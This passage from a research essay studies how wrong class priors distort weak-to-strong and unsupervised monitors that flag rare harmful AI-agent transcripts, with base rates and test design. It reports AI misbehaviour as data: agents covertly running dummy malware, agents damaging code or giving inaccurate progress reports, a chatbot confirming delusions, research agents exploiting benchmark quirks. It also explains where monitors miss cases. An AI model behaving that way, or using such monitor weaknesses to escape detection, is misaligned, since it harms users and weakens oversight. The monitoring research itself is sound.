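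The rule for chat replies also fixes the class balance. If the data include both orders of every pair and exactly one is true, half of all labels must be positive. For mathematics problems, the rule is that two different answers can't both be right. Labelling every answer correct would break this rule, but labelling every answer incorrect would not. No such rule applies to transcripts, because 10,000 of them could all be harmless without contradiction.

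ICM therefore has no fixed class prior, but class shares still affect it. The random starting labels are half positive on average. As the search continues, the model infers how common each class is from the labels already assigned. If about 1% of them are "harmful" and the model is calibrated, a new transcript gets that label only if the evidence favours harm by more than 99 to 1. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior over whole sets of behaviours. On that account, the class shares ICM favours depend on expectations that the model learned in pretraining and that nobody chose for the task.

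ICM did very well on balanced tasks. Finetuning on its labels gave 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for true labels and 67.0% for a CCS probe. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues note that the training sets were roughly balanced. They also had trouble reproducing the method. On the chat dataset, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

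Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods came close to ICM on some datasets. One is bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples and those labels are added to its prompt when it labels more. One version kept the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" answers out of 512. This works on balanced data, but if only 1% of transcripts are harmful, a random sample of 512 would include about five harmful ones, so about 59 of the 64 "harmful" labels would be wrong.

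### Training on 0% to 100% correct solutions

Canavan and colleagues varied the class balance of the training data on two tasks, using test sets that contained both classes. They measured AUROC, so their results show only whether imbalance prevents a method from finding the right direction, not whether the method misplaces the boundary.

One task used language models' solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of correct solutions in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%, and each method had to rank correct test solutions above incorrect ones. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

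The other task is closer to monitoring. Each example was a sequence of ten bash commands (text instructions that control a computer) from an AI agent that was either doing its assigned task or secretly downloading and running dummy malware. The training data were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. About two thirds of the 3,438 available sequences were safe, and a fifth of the total went into the test set, so a training set that is 99% safe can contain at most about 20 malicious sequences.

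They compared several kinds of method:

- Prompting: asking the model directly, or first showing it examples with random labels, bootstrapped labels or true labels. Bootstrapping stood in for ICM, which they did not run.
- Unsupervised probes: CCS, the principal-component probe and random probes.
- Supervised probes: one trained on true labels for the task, as a ceiling, and an easy-to-hard probe trained only on labelled statements about which number is larger.
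- Combinations: CCS with the easy labels added to its loss, and weighted sums of 128 or 256 random or principal-component probes.

The mathematics results partly contradicted the argument about means. When every training solution was incorrect, CCS and the principal-component probe did as well as on balanced data, or better. When every solution was correct, both did significantly worse, as expected. Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising and don't explain it. The model's internal estimate of correctness may vary more among incorrect solutions than among correct ones, which would leave the probe some variation to learn from even after the subtraction, but no one has tested this.

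That result did not carry over to the bash commands. The model was asked whether a sequence looked suspicious, so when all training sequences were safe, the right answer was always "No", just as it was always "False" for the incorrect solutions. Yet with 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, although CCS reached 0.75 with the smaller model on balanced data.

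The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use the bash training data, so the class balance of that data can't affect it. Its success with the larger model suggests that the information was there and that the other methods failed to find it. Even an AUROC of 0.87 is modest when harms are rare. If the scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts means about 2,240 false alarms at that AUROC and about 4,500 at 0.75. The supervisor in the running example catches the same 80 with 495 false alarms.

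Class imbalance only partly explains the poor results. Canavan and colleagues write that the unsupervised methods already did badly when half the sequences were safe, because of prominent features such as answer length, and that imbalance often made them worse. The test may also have been too easy, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, which gave the methods an accidental clue. Canavan and colleagues also used the test labels to choose which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". A monitoring team without labels couldn't do that, and might not notice that its probe had failed.

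Canavan and colleagues suggest roughly labeling the training set with a weak classifier and then resampling it to balance the classes, though they warn that prominent features could mislead that classifier too. They did not test finetuning or weak-to-strong methods, but they describe the confidence losses in weak-to-strong training as similar to the techniques they studied. The similarity is only partial. A student trained with the auxiliary confidence loss also has weak labels, which indicate what concept to learn and which answer means "harmful", so it is less likely to learn an unrelated feature. But the half-batch rule enforces an equal split more strictly than the mean subtraction in CCS, which requires only that the scores average 0, so a few high scores can balance many slightly negative ones.

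## When a wrong class prior changes what the student learns

A wrong class prior can damage a student in three ways. It can shift all the scores, so that the usual threshold flags too many or too few transcripts. It can make the student worse at ranking harmful transcripts above harmless ones. It can also teach the student a feature unrelated to harm that happens to split the data in the assumed proportions. Moving the threshold afterwards fixes only the first problem.

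### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Research on noisy labels explains why some errors do so little harm. The supervisor in the running example flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose its mistakes depend on nothing except whether a transcript is harmful. A transcript whose true probability of harm is p then gets a flag with probability

0.05(1 − p) + 0.80p = 0.05 + 0.75p

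This rises with p, so a student that learned the flag rates perfectly would put every transcript in the right order. Only the scale would be wrong, with an even chance of harm scored as 0.425 instead of 0.5. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing, in 2015, that maximising AUROC on labels like these leads to the same classifier as maximising it on true labels. Minimising the ordinary error rate takes more information. According to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), it is possible if one knows the class prior of the test data and how many examples are truly positive among those labelled positive and among those labelled negative.

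The ranking can also stay correct when some transcripts are easier to mislabel than others. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves this for a broad range of errors whose probability varies from example to example. But if the errors depend on a feature unrelated to harm, two equally harmless transcripts can get opposite labels every time, and the student learns to rank one above the other.

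### A weaker ranking

Even when the errors ignore everything except harm, a student needs more data to learn the right order from noisier labels. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) derives a limit on how far a classifier trained on a finite noisy sample can fall short of the best achievable AUROC. The limit is proportional to

2 / (θ − θ′)

where θ is the share of true positives among examples labelled positive, and θ′ is their share among examples labelled negative. With true labels this factor is 2. With the supervisor's flags, θ is 80/575 and θ′ is 20/9,425, which gives about 15. If a half-batch rule labels 5,000 transcripts as harmful, θ is at most 100/5,000 and the factor is at least 100.

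That comparison overstates the difference, because a set of 5,000 positives has less sampling error than a set of 575. The formula also describes a worst case, and a pretrained student already has some knowledge when training starts. Still, the formula shows that a wrong prior can weaken the ranking just by diluting the positive labels.

### A topic that half the transcripts share

The most serious damage occurs when something other than harm decides which transcripts fill the quota of positives. Suppose half of the 10,000 transcripts concern some irrelevant topic, such as database work, and that harm is equally common on and off the topic. The student scores each transcript by

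score = 3 × harm + 0.1 × topic

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. This student is excellent. Every harmful transcript scores at least 3 and every harmless one at most 0.1.

A median threshold still labels 5,000 transcripts as harmful. These are the 100 harmful transcripts, which score highest, and 4,900 harmless transcripts on the topic, which score 0.1 instead of 0. The harm feature can't distinguish between harmless transcripts, so the topic feature determines 98% of the positive labels even though its weight is thirty times smaller.

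A student trained on these labels learns to detect the topic. Each positive label raises the weights of the features present in that transcript, and of the 5,000 transcripts labeled positive, 4,950 contain the topic and 100 contain harm. A classifier that looked only at the topic would agree with 99% of all the labels, while one that detected harm perfectly would agree with 51%.

The auxiliary confidence loss also uses the weak labels, which move the student's predictions in the right direction. As shown earlier, the prediction that minimizes this loss at α = 0.75 is a quarter of the weak label plus three quarters of the hardened prediction. This gives the following averages.

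| Transcripts | Number | Average weak label | Hardened label | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Harmless, on the topic, above the median | 4,900 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Other harmless | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

Harmful transcripts still have the highest average target, but their margin over the harmless transcripts on the topic has shrunk from 0.75 to about 0.19. Both groups have the same hardened label, so only the weak labels separate them, and the loss multiplies that difference by 1 − α. A threshold of 0.5 now falls between the average target for harmless transcripts on the topic (0.76) and the average for transcripts off it (0.01), so the student learns to detect the topic instead of harm.

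A logistic regression on these two features, trained fully on these targets, would end with a weight of 6.5 on harm and 5.5 on the topic. Trained on the weak labels alone, it would end with 4.3 and 0. The student with the confidence loss still ranks all 10,000 transcripts correctly. But suppose a new transcript is off the topic and shows signs of harm only half as strong as usual. The harm feature adds about 3.3 to its score, while the topic feature adds 5.5 to the score of every harmless transcript on the topic, so the new transcript ranks below about half of the harmless ones. The original student would have ranked it above all of them, with 1.5 against 0.1.

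A short training run could do worse, because it may stop after learning to recognise the topic well but harm poorly. With the weak labels alone, learning to recognise harm within the topic lowers the total loss by about 92. With the confidence loss, the reduction is only about 7, whereas learning the topic lowers the loss by about 3,400. Most of the remaining incentive to detect harm comes from the 50 harmful transcripts off the topic.

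These figures are calculations about an invented student with two features. Nobody has published the corresponding experiment, which would train a language model with the confidence loss on data with rare harms and a known distraction that splits the data evenly. Canavan and colleagues write that they knew of no earlier work on class imbalance in unsupervised methods for steering language models, but there are close parallels in computer vision.

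### Measured cases from computer vision

Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that learn to represent images without labels. These networks learn to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, and the usual methods add a term that stops them from giving every picture the same output. Assran and colleagues proved that several of these methods favour features that divide the data into clusters of about equal size. One of the methods uses the entropy of the average prediction as its extra term, which is the same balance term that Bridle and colleagues used in 1991.

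Their demonstration closely resembles the topic example. They placed a handwritten digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture, with some digits much more common than others, while the ten object classes stayed equally common. With a prior that assumed equally sized clusters, the network discarded the digit. When they replaced it with one that matched the digits' true frequencies, the network kept the digit, and the pictures it treated as most similar had the same digit.

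They also changed the class balance within each batch. Normally a batch contained pictures from 960 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the unbalanced version it contained only two classes, or eight for a method with larger batches, although each picture was still equally likely to appear across training. Accuracy at recognising ImageNet classes fell by 17.7 percentage points for two methods and 11.2 for a third, while performance at estimating distances in a scene hardly changed. Images generated from one network's learned features suggested that it had shifted from representing kinds of object to representing shape, pose and texture. Two other methods, which had no term of this kind, lost less than one point on ImageNet.

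Matching the prior to the data helped, though by less. On photographs of 8,142 plant and animal species, some far more common than others, using the true class shares raised accuracy at identifying species from 29.1% to 32.1%. Wrongly assuming unequal clusters also did harm. When Assran and colleagues did this on the nearly balanced ImageNet, accuracy on another set of pictures fell from 81.7% to 63.8%. These networks had no weak labels to correct them, so the effect may differ in size for a finetuned student.

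Training a model on its own predictions can also remove its reliance on an irrelevant feature. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) trained a network on coloured digits whose colour usually predicted the label, then self-trained it on unlabelled digits whose colour was unrelated to the label. Its accuracy on the new digits rose from 82% to 91%. When colour predicted the label even more reliably in the original data, the network relied on it more, and self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

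Their analysis explains both results with a loss of e^(−|score|), which acts much like entropy. Suppose an irrelevant feature randomly moves a score up or down by 0.1. If the score is 3, the average loss rises slightly, from 0.0498 to 0.0500, so training reduces the feature's weight. If the score is 0, the loss falls from 1 to 0.90, so training increases the weight. Confident examples therefore help remove irrelevant features, while examples near the boundary reinforce them.

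Chen and colleagues assumed equally common classes, so a boundary can fall between two well-separated groups. A median rule on data with 1% harmful transcripts puts the boundary through the middle of the harmless ones. Nearly all the data then lie in the region where an irrelevant feature gains weight. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, but the same calculation suggests that self-training would no longer correct such features and would tend to amplify them.

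### When a wrong prior is harmless, correctable or destructive

A wrong prior is harmless when it is close to the base rate, or when the weak labels easily outweigh it. It is correctable when it shifts all log-odds by the same amount, or when the distorted labels still average highest for the transcripts most likely to be harmful. It is destructive when it forces many labels, those labels carry a large weight, and an unrelated feature determines which transcripts receive them. The table applies this to the topic example. Its figures for the prior and for α are average targets for harmless transcripts on the topic, and a threshold of 0.5 flags those transcripts once their average target exceeds 0.5.

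| Condition | Little damage | Serious damage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between ρ and π | 0.08 when ρ is 5.75% | Above 0.5 when ρ exceeds about 33% | Calculated at α = 0.75; Assran and colleagues measured the effect of wrong priors on images |
| Size of α | 0.24 at α = 0.2 | Above 0.5 when α exceeds about 0.47 | Calculated with a median threshold |
| Separation of the classes at the start | Accuracy rose from 82% to 91% | Accuracy fell from 72% to 67% | Chen and colleagues measured this with balanced classes |
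| An evenly split feature | 52% of transcripts on the topic lie above the median | 99% lie above the median | Calculated; Assran and colleagues measured a similar effect with digits |

The first row uses a prior of 5.75%, the prior OpenAI's released code would use with hard weak labels. With that prior, only 475 harmless transcripts get a positive label, too few to make the average transcript on the topic look harmful.

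A small α limits both the harm from a wrong class prior and the benefit of the confidence loss. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) set α to 0.2 because the confidence term was unstable in small batches, and found that the term improved the student slightly. With α at 0.2, harmful transcripts in the topic example would have an average target of 0.84, well above the 0.24 for harmless transcripts on the topic.

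Good separation at the start is not enough, since the student in the topic example separates the classes perfectly. Poor separation makes things worse. If the student ranked harmful transcripts no better than chance, only half would land above the median, and at α = 0.75 their average target would fall from 0.95 to about 0.58. Harmless transcripts would average 0.39, so the weak labels would still provide some guidance.

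Whether an unrelated feature determines the split depends on what else varies among the harmless transcripts. In the topic example, only the topic varies. If their scores also vary by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, half the topic's weight, 84% of the harmless transcripts on the topic land above the median. With a standard deviation of 0.1, 69% do, and with 1, 52% do, barely more than chance. If that variation reflects mild signs of harm, such as an agent reading files it didn't need, a median split teaches the student to separate more suspicious transcripts from less suspicious ones. The threshold would still be badly placed, but the ranking might not be much worse.

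Real transcripts probably contain many features that could dominate what the student learns, such as length, programming language or the type of task. A feature needn't divide the data exactly in half to do so. If only 30% of transcripts were on the topic, they would fill about 3,000 of the 5,000 places, and the student would fill the rest using its next most influential feature. Prominent features can also dominate without a class prior. In tests on news comments, most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tried picked out toxicity even when the prompt asked about a different kind of incivility. To show how much damage an incorrect prior causes, an experiment would therefore have to compare the same distraction under a correct prior and an incorrect one.

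### Rare groups and rare classes

The supervisor's training data and the student's can also have mismatched proportions, even if the loss contains no class prior. When Jeon and colleagues used a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs to label distorted ones, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a narrower mismatch, in which one group of examples is more common in one dataset than in the other.

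A group is different from a class. In Waterbirds, one of their four image datasets, the classes are waterbirds and landbirds. The majority group shows birds against their usual background, and the minority group shows waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so both groups contain both classes. The minority group makes up 5% of the original training set, whereas waterbirds make up 23%. In a dataset that Liu and colleagues built, cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors. Its minority group is also 5%, but exactly half of the pictures show cats, so a class prior of one half would be correct despite the rare group.

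Their theory concerns plain training with squared error, where the student has plenty of data. Let m_sup, m_stu and m_test be the minority group's share in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. If the two models represent the groups in very different ways, the student's improvement over its supervisor is proportional to

(k − 1) + D × [ (m_test − m_sup)² − (m_stu − m_sup)² ]

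Here k, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the groups is, and D measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The last term reduces the gain by the squared difference between the minority shares in the two training sets. If the minority share is 40% in the supervisor's training set, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test set, the bracket equals −0.08. If k is 2, the student then does worse than its supervisor once D exceeds 12.5, however many examples it has.

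The square appears because a fitted line's expected squared error grows with the square of the distance from the average of the data it was fitted to. A student that doesn't share the supervisor's representation of the groups in effect learns from the supervisor's line at the average of the student's own data. If the student shares some of that representation, the formula has more terms, and the best minority share for the student may differ from the supervisor's.

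Liu and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of models drawn from five pretrained image models. They trained only the final layer of each model and used test sets with balanced groups. When the supervisor had learned from balanced groups, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 comparisons. When the supervisor had learned from the original unbalanced data, moving the student's data towards balance reduced the gain in 32 of 40. Balancing only the student's data can therefore make weak-to-strong training less effective.

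This result doesn't apply directly to rare classes. In the theory, changing a group's share leaves the distribution of correct answers unchanged, but changing a class's share changes that distribution by definition. The experiments also used plain training, so they show the effect of mismatched data, not of a prior inside the loss.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no information about groups. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the examples about which the student is most confident, often between 20% and 60% of the data, and train the student again on those examples' weak labels. They replace cross-entropy with generalised cross-entropy:

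(1 − f_w^q) / q

where f_w is the probability the student gives to the weak label. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a weak label to which the student gives a probability of 0.01 costs 1.4 instead of 4.6, so a confident student pays less for disagreeing with a mistaken supervisor.

The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with a mean relative improvement of 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background improved by 21%. Liu and colleagues also tried the auxiliary confidence loss on Waterbirds, with α between 0.2 and 0.8. Their remedy's relative improvement in average accuracy exceeded the confidence loss's by 5.2 points when the student's data came from the original set, where 23% of the birds are waterbirds, and by 5.9 points when the student's classes were balanced.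 These results give no sign that moderate class imbalance hurt the confidence loss, but the supervisor's data also differed between the two tests, and 23% is a much milder imbalance than 1%.

When an unbalanced supervisor taught a student with balanced groups, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and their weak labels were nearly always correct. Liu and colleagues think selecting confident examples helps here partly because it removes the minority group, which brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's. This is safe for Waterbirds because discarding waterbirds on land still leaves many waterbirds on water to learn from. But if the harmful class itself is rare and selection removes it, the student has no other group of harmful examples to learn from.

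Under the normal distributions used earlier for pseudo-labels, and with a calibrated student, keeping the most confident 20% of the 10,000 transcripts retains an average of 0.2 harmful ones. Keeping 40% retains about one, and keeping 60% retains about four. The harmful transcripts that remain are the ones that look most harmless. Liu and colleagues did not test the remedy on a class this rare. Selecting confident examples separately for each class would keep more harmful transcripts but, as with pseudo-labels, would bring back a class prior.

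## Rare harmful behaviour: real base rates and tests that reveal the error

The damage from a class prior of one half depends on how rare harmful behaviour is. The running example assumes a rate of 1%. Measured rates range from a few per cent to less than 0.1%, depending on what researchers count as harmful and how they look for it.

### Measured base rates

The largest count comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with a developer's own chatbot, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 1,140 of them (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale.

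Errors at either stage change the estimated base rate. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the true rate may be about a tenth higher. False positives could affect the estimate more. If the two stages together wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about 750 of the 1,140 cases. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's, but a rating one step too high would still count a moderate case as severe.

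*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and deployed coding agents. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed 29,896 occasions when the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. In a second pass, it rejected nearly half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118, or 78 for every 100 sessions. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining cases and put the precision at 93%.

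Few of these episodes are the kind a safety monitor is meant to catch. In 90.5% of them the developer lost only effort and trust. In 1,372 the agent damaged the code, the project or something outside it, and in 11 the damage was hard to reverse, as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. The figure of 11 is also the least certain. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity rating in only 64% of test cases. If one in 200 of the 14,587 episodes it put in the lowest category, lost effort and trust, had really caused damage that was hard to reverse, the true number would be about 84. Tang and colleagues also counted only cases in which the developer objected, so an agent that successfully hid its misbehaviour would not appear in the data.

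Harmful requests are more common. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish text, cites results from real user traffic, where the classifier Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of inputs and 77.7% of its flags were correct. Harmful requests therefore made up 2.2% of the traffic, plus any that the classifier missed.

| Behaviour | Count | Rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in Polish | 2.83 flags per 100 inputs, 77.7% of them correct | at least 2.2% | One classifier |
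| Severe potential to distort beliefs | about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations | 0.076% | Small model, then a larger one |
| Agent misalignment of any kind | 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions | 78 per 100 sessions | GPT-5.4 in two passes, only where developers objected |
| Agent damage that was hard to reverse | 11 episodes in 20,574 sessions | 0.05% | As above, with a severity rating |

Base rates vary by topic within a single service. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, which includes distorted beliefs, in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. Rates also change over time. In Tang and colleagues' data, misalignment per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violated instructions and inaccurate progress reports made up a growing share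 of the remaining cases. A prior estimated from last year's sessions could therefore be wrong today, and the changing mix of misbehaviour also violates the label-shift assumption.

### What a balanced test hides

A detector that flags 95% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% on a balanced test, but only 16% at a base rate of 1% and 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

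precision = TPR · π / [ TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π) ]

When π is small, precision depends mostly on how the false positive rate compares with the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are against real attacks. If only 0.1% are attacks, the false positive rate must fall to 0.1% to keep precision about the same. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a classifier that searches the web for documents in a rare language. With 99% precision and recall (the true positive rate) on balanced data, it would find 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in that language. But among 100 billion web pages, even a false positive rate of 0.01% would add 10 million documents in other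 languages, so only about one in a thousand retrieved documents would be in the rare language.

The Polish classifiers show the same effect. On the traffic where Bielik Guard's precision was 77.7%, two other classifiers had precisions of 31.6% and 11.4%. The test sets in *Baszta* are 43.7% and 100% harmful. False alarms are impossible on the second set, so a classifier that flagged everything would score perfectly. *Baszta* warns that classifier rankings on such sets do not carry over to real traffic.

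Small test sets add uncertainty that a balanced score does not show. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, therefore reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for each error rate. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 200 harmless examples. Its measured precision is 100%, but its false positive rate could be as high as 1.9%. If its recall could be as low as 90%, its precision at a 1% base rate could be as low as 33%. Tests can also underestimate precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that testers often deliberately choose difficult harmless cases, and a detector may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

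### What each metric registers

The four students in the table all assign the same score to any given transcript and differ only in which scores they flag. The scores follow the normal distributions used earlier for pseudo-labels, and 1% of transcripts are harmful.

| What the student flags | Share flagged | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy on a balanced test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
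| Probability above 0.5, prior of 1% | 0.15% | 10% | 67% | 99.05% | 55% | 0.92 |
| Probability above 0.5, prior of 50% | 17% | 84% | 5% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| The top half of all transcripts | 50% | 98% | 2% | 51% | 74% | 0.92 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | undefined | 99% | 50% | 0.92 |

At the true base rate, the student with the correct prior has almost the same accuracy as one that never flags anything. On a balanced test, the student that assumes equal classes is much more accurate, and the one with the correct prior does little better than chance. A researcher who compares losses on balanced tests with a threshold of 0.5 therefore selects for a prior of one half. The student with the correct prior has a recall of only 10% at that threshold, but it would catch 57% of harmful transcripts at the threshold of 0.05 from the earlier cost example.

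AUROC is the same for all four students, and it can also be the same for detectors that rank transcripts very differently. For example, two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.92 on the 10,000 transcripts. If one puts 84 of the 100 harmful transcripts at the very top and scatters the other 16 at random, a reviewer working down the list finds 84 harmful transcripts without a false alarm. If the other ranks every harmful transcript just below the most suspicious 8% of harmless ones, the reviewer has to read 792 harmless transcripts before finding a harmful one.

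A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, makes that difference obvious. But the curve depends on the base rate. In the normal example, the threshold that catches half of the harmful transcripts gives a precision of 96% on a balanced test and 18% at a base rate of 1%. A curve drawn from balanced data is therefore misleading until it is recalculated for the real base rate with the formula for precision. The curve also covers every possible threshold, so it doesn't show where the student's own probabilities would put the boundary. The share of transcripts flagged shows this, and so does comparing the student's average predicted probability with the base rate.

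PGR has the same limitations as the metric used to compute it. EleutherAI computed PGR from AUROC, which does not change when the classification threshold shifts. Balanced accuracy does change with the threshold, but it favours methods that assume a prior of one half. Accuracy at the true base rate makes PGR erratic, because the supervisor and the ceiling may score almost the same. If they score 99.0% and 99.2%, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

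### Test sets since Burns and colleagues

Weak-to-strong researchers have mostly kept the balanced design that Burns and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues measured PGR on three yes-or-no tasks: comparing chat replies, checking mathematical answers and checking code. One method their AI agents devised reached a PGR of 0.93 on the chat task, partly by rewarding the student when swapping the two replies turned a probability p into 1 − p. That reward assumes an even class split, which is correct for comparisons but not justified for single transcripts, where there is no pair to swap.

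The agents also exploited accidental patterns in the data, such as the tendency of the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem to be right. An automated search can exploit any regularity in its test set, including an even class split. As AI systems do more of this research, balanced benchmarks may increasingly favour methods that depend on balance.

Xu and colleagues followed the setup of Burns and colleagues for science questions, product reviews and tweets, added two datasets of chatbot replies, and reported test accuracy. On one of the reply datasets, the auxiliary confidence loss beat plain training for all six pairs of models, by up to 1.7 points. On the other, it did slightly worse for five of the six pairs. These figures help in choosing a loss for comparisons, but they give no information about a rare class.

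Three recent papers change the data, but none trains a student on weak labels at several base rates and then reports how many cases it flags. Jeon and colleagues distorted the images but did not study changes in how common each class was. Liu and colleagues varied the share of a minority group rather than a class, and judged the student mainly by accuracy. Canavan and colleagues came closest by varying the class balance of the training data, but they measured only AUROC and tested no weak-to-strong methods. They warn that when nobody has true labels for the real task, an inadequate method may go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

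### How many transcripts a test needs

One reason for the gap is the time it takes to find harmful transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, a team must read about 100,000 random transcripts to find 100 harmful ones. At five minutes each, that takes 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Using fewer harmful transcripts would make the estimate of a detector's recall less precise. If a detector catches 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 71% to 87%. If it catches 8 out of 10, the interval runs from 49% to 94%.

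Finding no harm in a sample of transcripts is also weak evidence that there is none. If the base rate is π, n independent transcripts are all harmless with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. This is 5% when n is 3,000 and π is 0.1%, so a team that finds no harm in 3,000 transcripts can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n. The same rule applies to a detector's false alarms. An error rate of one in 2,000 could explain most of the severe cases in Sharma and colleagues' data, and ruling it out would require checking about 6,000 harmless conversations and finding no false alarms.

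These numbers assume that cases occur independently, but they often don't. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions contained misalignment when the previous session in the same project did, compared with 34% when the previous session didn't. Three thousand transcripts from a handful of projects therefore contain less information than 3,000 that each come from a different project.

A team can avoid reading most transcripts by sampling according to a detector's score. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are harmful, the detector with true and false positive rates of 95% and 5% flags 5,090, including 95 harmful ones. The team reads all of these plus a random 1% of the other 94,910, about 6,040 in total. Each harmful transcript in the 1% sample counts as 100, because it had a 1-in-100 chance of being selected. The estimated number of harmful transcripts is right on average as long as every transcript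 has a known chance of selection above zero.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single audit. The unflagged transcripts include five harmful ones, and there is a 95% chance that the sample contains none of them. The team would then estimate 95 harmful transcripts and a recall of 100%. If the sample contains one, the team would estimate 195 harmful transcripts. If the team finds no harmful transcripts among 949 low-scoring ones, there could still be up to about 300 undetected ones by the 3/n rule, so the detector's true recall could be as low as 24%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the team would have to read about 12,000 low-scoring transcripts and find nothing harmful.

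Harmful transcripts with low scores are also the most worrying, since an agent that hides its actions well will produce them. If the team samples by the scores of the student it is testing, it is least likely to select the harmful transcripts that the student misses. Using scores from several unrelated detectors helps, because a harmful transcript then has a low chance of selection only if all of them miss it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests confining checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. For agents, the equivalent might be sessions with access to a live system, although the estimate would then apply only to those sessions.

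### A test that would expose a hidden prior

An experiment on the training method itself avoids most of this difficulty, because it doesn't need real misbehaviour. Researchers can take a large labelled dataset, such as product reviews, and draw three training sets of equal size with 50%, 10% and 1% positives. One supervisor, trained once, labels all three, so its error rates stay the same. At each base rate, they train the same student once with plain cross-entropy on the weak labels and three times with the auxiliary confidence loss, using a prior of one half, the mean weak label or the true base rate.

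Every student is then tested on the same set of 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. That is enough to measure a recall of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points and a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. These two rates can then be used to calculate precision at any base rate. If the test set's class balance changed along with the training set's, precision and accuracy would change even for identical students.

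The table shows what share of a test set with 1% positives each student would flag at a threshold of 0.5 if it ranked examples as in the normal example and followed its prior exactly. Recall is in brackets.

| Positives in the training data | Prior equal to the training base rate | Prior of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% (84%) | 17% (84%) |
| 10% | 2.2% (46%) | 45% (97%) |
| 1% | 0.15% (10%) | 50% (98%) |

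After balanced training the two students are identical, so they give the same results on any test set. Rarer positives in training make the student with the matching prior flag less and the other flag more, while AUROC stays at 0.92. Correcting the matching-prior student's log-odds for the difference between the training and test base rates brings its flag rate to 0.15% in every row. In the bottom row those base rates are already equal, so the same correction changes nothing for the other student, which still flags half the test set.

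A real student's ranking may also suffer. Researchers can test this by comparing AUROC, and recall among the top 1% of scores, between students trained at the same base rate with different priors. Comparing across base rates would mix in another effect, because a training set of 10,000 with 1% positives contains only 100 of them, which weakens every method. A second series of runs could add an irrelevant word to half of the reviews and measure how much it raises the scores of negative reviews. Each setting needs several random draws, because so much depends on which 100 positives the student sees. It also needs more than one batch size, because the batch size limits how few positives OpenAI's released code can assign.

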